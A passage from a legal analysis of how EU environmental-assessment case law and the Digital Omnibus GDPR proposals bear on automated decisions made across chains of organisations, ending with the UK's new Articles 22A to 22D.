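Developers and governments can avoid an environmental assessment by dividing a project into pieces that each look harmless. The Court of Justice has repeatedly stopped this. In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, 2004), Spain had not assessed a 13-kilometre section of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona, and argued that the section was not a long-distance line. The Court rejected this argument because it would let a state exempt any long railway by building it in short sections.

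In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, Ireland required environmental assessments only for projects above certain sizes, such as 50 hectares for peat extraction. Many small operators worked below that limit. Nobody had planned to divide the work this way, but together they destroyed valuable bogs without a single assessment. The Court held that Ireland could not set thresholds by size alone if this exempted all projects of a certain type even though their combined effects would be significant.

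The Irish case resembles the problem with AI chains more closely than the Spanish one does, because independent peat extractors caused the damage without a common plan. The five employers are more like those extractors. SCHUFA's scoring and a bank's refusal can look like the two sections of the Spanish railway, and the Court of Justice used a similar argument about circumvention when it decided SCHUFA.

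In *Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen* (C-531/13), decided in 2015, an Austrian municipality objected to a permit for exploratory gas drilling. The Court held that the authority, when deciding whether the drilling needed an assessment, could not consider only projects of the same kind or only those within the municipality's borders. By contrast, Article 35(1) of the GDPR provides for shared assessments only of "similar" operations. Under the environmental rule, it would not matter that one company in Nora's case compares passports and another ranks tenants, as long as their effects fall on the same person.

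### How well environmental assessment works

The legal duty has not ensured good assessments. In *Cumulative effects assessment* (2002), Cooper and Sheate reviewed 50 British environmental statements and found that developers covered cumulative effects unevenly and often incompletely. Canada made cumulative effects assessment a legal requirement in the 1990s, but Duinker and Greig argued in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006) that the practice fell so far short of its promise that continuing it unchanged did more harm than good.

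Duinker and Greig blamed this partly on the design. A developer wants approval for its own project, so it has little reason to study a whole region thoroughly, and it knows little about what others will build later. They recommended moving more of the work to regional studies. The same problem would arise if the GDPR simply required each controller to describe cumulative effects. The logistics company would probably add a paragraph saying that other employers may use similar software, and leave its severity rating unchanged.

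Both publications are old, and they evaluate the quality of assessments rather than what happened to rivers or wildlife, so they do not show how much damage the duty has prevented. But environmental assessors still found cumulative effects difficult when they had public records, visible sites and an authority that can refuse permission, all of which controllers would lack at the start.

Some features would also be hard to transfer. Regulators can tell from a river which factories matter to one another, but nothing in Nora's application showed in advance that the new screening firm and the landlord would both subtract points. Unlike a factory, which stays where it is, an AI agent can replace a supplier within seconds, faster than any authority could issue a permit.

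A permit would be more realistic for a few systems that affect very many people, such as a national credit agency's score or a vendor's system that screens applicants for most large employers in a region. For other systems, strategic environmental assessment may be a more useful model. Under Directive 2001/42/EC, public authorities assess certain plans and programmes, such as a region's waste or transport plan, before anyone applies to build a particular project. A data protection authority could similarly study tenant screening as a whole, using its powers to order information from every company involved, and publish its findings. It could do the study now, but national law or the GDPR would need to change to require landlords and screening firms to use the findings in their own DPIAs.

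### The Digital Omnibus so far

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) describes it as an attempt to overhaul significant parts of the EU's digital rules. The Commission put its changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal the same day. Legislators have finished work on that proposal, while the changes to the GDPR have moved more slowly.

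The member states were due to agree on a position in June 2026. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. Another attempt to agree failed on 7 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors agreed on a text, document 14756/26, on 21 October. The Council of the EU confirmed the agreement the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

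Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, which it did not have on 25 October. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the rules on data protection and online privacy, which the privacy organisation noyb analysed in its *Ranking* (2026). Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. The Parliament may therefore adopt a position that differs from the draft report. EU leaders had wanted agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026.

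The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, shows the Commission's wording and the proposed changes article by article. Governments negotiated for four more months, so the October text may differ in places.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft | Effect on the gap between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for a company that cannot identify the people concerned | Keeps the definition and adds an article on coded data | Commission: widens it. Council: leaves most of it untouched |
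| Notices (Art. 13) | Fewer notices in simple, low-risk relationships | Same idea, with stricter conditions | Untouched |
| Access requests (Arts. 12 and 15) | Refusal possible if someone misuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Refusal possible if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention | Commission: widens it. Council: may widen it slightly |
| Automated decisions (Art. 22) | Contract exception applies even if a human could decide | Returns to a "right not to be subject" to such decisions | Commission: widens it. Council: largely untouched |
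| Design duties (Art. 25) | No change | Extends them to processors | Narrows it slightly |
| DPIAs (Art. 35) | EU-wide lists, form and method, which the Commission adopts | The same, but the EDPB establishes them | Could narrow or widen it, depending on the content |

### Who counts as handling personal data

The change with the greatest effect on chains is to the definition of personal data, not to the articles on decisions and assessments. Under the Commission's definition, information is not personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient can.

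Suppose a payment app sends people's shopping histories to an analytics firm under code numbers, and the firm cannot tell whose they are. The firm calculates a risk index for each code and sells the results to a lender, which can match the codes to its applicants. Under the Commission's text, the analytics firm could argue that it processes no personal data. If that argument succeeded, the firm would have no duty to carry out a DPIA or answer access requests, and Article 22 would not apply to it. This would reopen the gap that the Court of Justice closed for credit scores in SCHUFA.

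The Council's June draft expressly covers this situation. If the firm passes coded data to someone who may be able to identify the people, both the transfer and the recipient's use count as processing data about identifiable people. The firm would at least be responsible for the sale. The draft covers the firm's earlier calculation less clearly, so the firm might still dispute a request to explain the index.

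Journalists' accounts of the October text differ. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) report that the Council keeps the current definition of personal data, whereas Rijo describes a relative definition backed by a new article. Both accounts can be correct if the October text follows the June draft, which leaves the definition unchanged but adds an article accepting that some recipients may be unable to identify anyone from coded data.

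### Notices and access requests

The Commission would exempt a controller from most of Article 13 if it has a clear relationship with the person, its activity is not data-intensive, and the person probably already knows who it is and why it wants their data. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the exemption does not apply if the controller passes the data on, makes automated decisions or carries out high-risk processing. The Council's draft also excludes complex processing and large amounts of data from the exemption.

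These limits exclude almost every chain from the exemption. The GDPR's definition of "recipient" even includes processors, so on a strict reading a plumber who keeps customers' addresses with a hosting company could not use the exemption. Neither text changes Article 14, which covers data not obtained from the person concerned and matters more for companies like the credit agency.

Access requests are more important, because someone like Clara has to send one to each company to trace an error. Under the Commission's wording, a company could charge a fee or refuse if she "abuses" her rights for purposes other than protecting her data. A hostile company could call Clara's wish for a phone contract such a purpose, even though she also wants to correct a wrong entry.

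A single refusal is enough to stop her. If each of the four companies refused one request in ten, independently of the others, she would get all four answers in about 66 per cent of cases. If each refused one in twenty, she would get them in about 81 per cent. A rule that causes few refusals at any single company can therefore block a fairly large share of people who have to ask several.

The Council's draft requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention in light of all the circumstances. This narrower test would hardly cover Clara. Some governments wanted to require only that companies have reasonable grounds to believe a request was excessive. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, the Presidency warned that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights, conflict with recent case law and lead to more disputes.

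### Automated decisions

The Commission proposes to replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a rule that allows such decisions "only where" a listed situation applies. This would end the dispute about whether people have to invoke Article 22, since a decision outside the list would clearly be unlawful. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. On the wording alone, that objection seems only partly right, because "only where" still prohibits decisions in any other situation.

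The more important change is to the exception for contracts. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The fact that an employee could easily read 60 applications would no longer count against Nora's landlord.

A credit agency might benefit too. The exception covers a contract between the person and "a" controller, who need not be the one taking the decision. An agency could argue that its score is necessary for the bank's loan, without waiting for a national law such as Germany's section 37a BDSG to authorise it. The SCHUFA ruling would probably survive, because the terms it rests on would stay. The agency would still owe applicants a human review of its own score. But more chains could run without any human. Neither text specifies whose decision it is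 when a bank combines four scores.

The Council seems to have rejected most of this. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council had apparently dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. The June draft restores the language of a right, and the Presidency's list of simplifications from the same month does not mention automated decisions. Legislators could still keep the clause about other means, which would loosen the contract exception even if the rest of Article 22 stayed the same.

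### One form and one method for DPIAs

The Commission and the Council both want to replace the 27 national lists of processing that requires a DPIA with a single EU list. They also want an EU list of processing that needs no DPIA, and a common DPIA form and method. Under the Commission's text, the EDPB would propose the lists, form and method, and the Commission could change them before adopting them. Under the Council's draft, the EDPB would establish them itself, and the Commission could make the form and method binding. The EDPB would have to prepare them within nine months of the date the new rules apply and review them at least every three years.

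Neither text changes who has to write a DPIA, what it must contain or which processing it covers. But a common method would make assessments easier to compare, and joint controllers such as the ECB would no longer have to negotiate a method themselves. Adding a question about other organisations' systems to the EDPB's form would also have more effect if every controller had to use the form.

The list of exempt processing carries the opposite risk. An identity check that only compares two names looks harmless enough to exempt, but such a check led to both deductions that made Nora lose her viewing. If the EDPB judged each kind of processing separately, it would repeat Ireland's mistake with the peat bogs. It could avoid this by exempting an activity only where no other organisation uses the result to make a decision about someone.

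The Council's extension of Article 25 to processors would also help a little. A vendor that screens applicants for many employers would have its own duty to design the software with people's rights in mind, even when it acts only on the employers' instructions. Under the current text, the employers are mainly the ones who have to demand this.

### Simplification or deregulation?

The Commission argues that companies can have simpler rules without people losing protection. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the Commissioner responsible for data protection, said in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation". The argument is convincing for the single list, because a company that operates in ten countries gains from consulting one list instead of ten, and nobody obviously loses.

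In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed the proposed common lists and forms for DPIAs but urged legislators not to change the definition of personal data. The Council's Presidency took a similar view of the definition, arguing that if whether data is personal depends on what each company can do with it, the GDPR would apply unevenly and regulators would find it harder to hold anyone accountable. This objection seems right for chains of organisations, because a regulator would have to establish whether each company could identify people from the data before it knew whether it had any power over that company.

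A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the proposal weakens workers' data rights, according to Turki's (2026) summary in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. Turki also recalls that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work. An employer could easily say that a request made to support a wage claim serves a purpose other than data protection. The objection is strong against the Commission's text and weaker against the Council's, although an employer could still allege abusive intent when a union organises hundreds of requests.

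Critics also point out that the Commission published no full impact assessment of its proposal. Many governments raised this in the Council, and the Presidency agreed that the omission made the proposal harder to examine. *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, an analysis of the data rules by Berjon, an independent expert, finds that a few provisions really simplify the rules, but that more would work against the Commission's own aims.

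The Council's version has critics too. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a netzpolitik.org report on the October agreement, criticises it for making data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection, and for opening personal data to AI training. The Council removed a separate article on AI from the June draft, but kept a recital under which developing AI can be a legitimate interest.

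### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires controllers to consider how far profiling contributed to it.
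- Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions.
- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

A British bank can therefore let software refuse loans without showing that automation is necessary, obtaining explicit consent or relying on a special law, as long as it uses no sensitive data and has an ordinary legal basis. It must still give the applicant information about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

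The duty to inform people of decisions about them is an improvement for someone who would otherwise never learn that software had rejected her, but it falls on the controller that took the decision. The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it. If they treat only the bank's refusal as the decision, the applicant can contest it with the bank, which does not know how the agency calculated the score. She could still ask the agency for her data, but its duty to explain the logic would be open to dispute, as it was in Germany before 2023.

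The UK reform therefore probably widens the gap for decisions that involve several organisations. The government could narrow it again under Article 22D, for example by specifying that an employee who sees only a total score is not meaningfully involved. It could also use the same power to exempt such decisions. The UK kept the DPIA, so a British agency and a British bank must each still assess their own high-risk processing, but they have no clearer duty than their EU counterparts to examine how the two systems work together.
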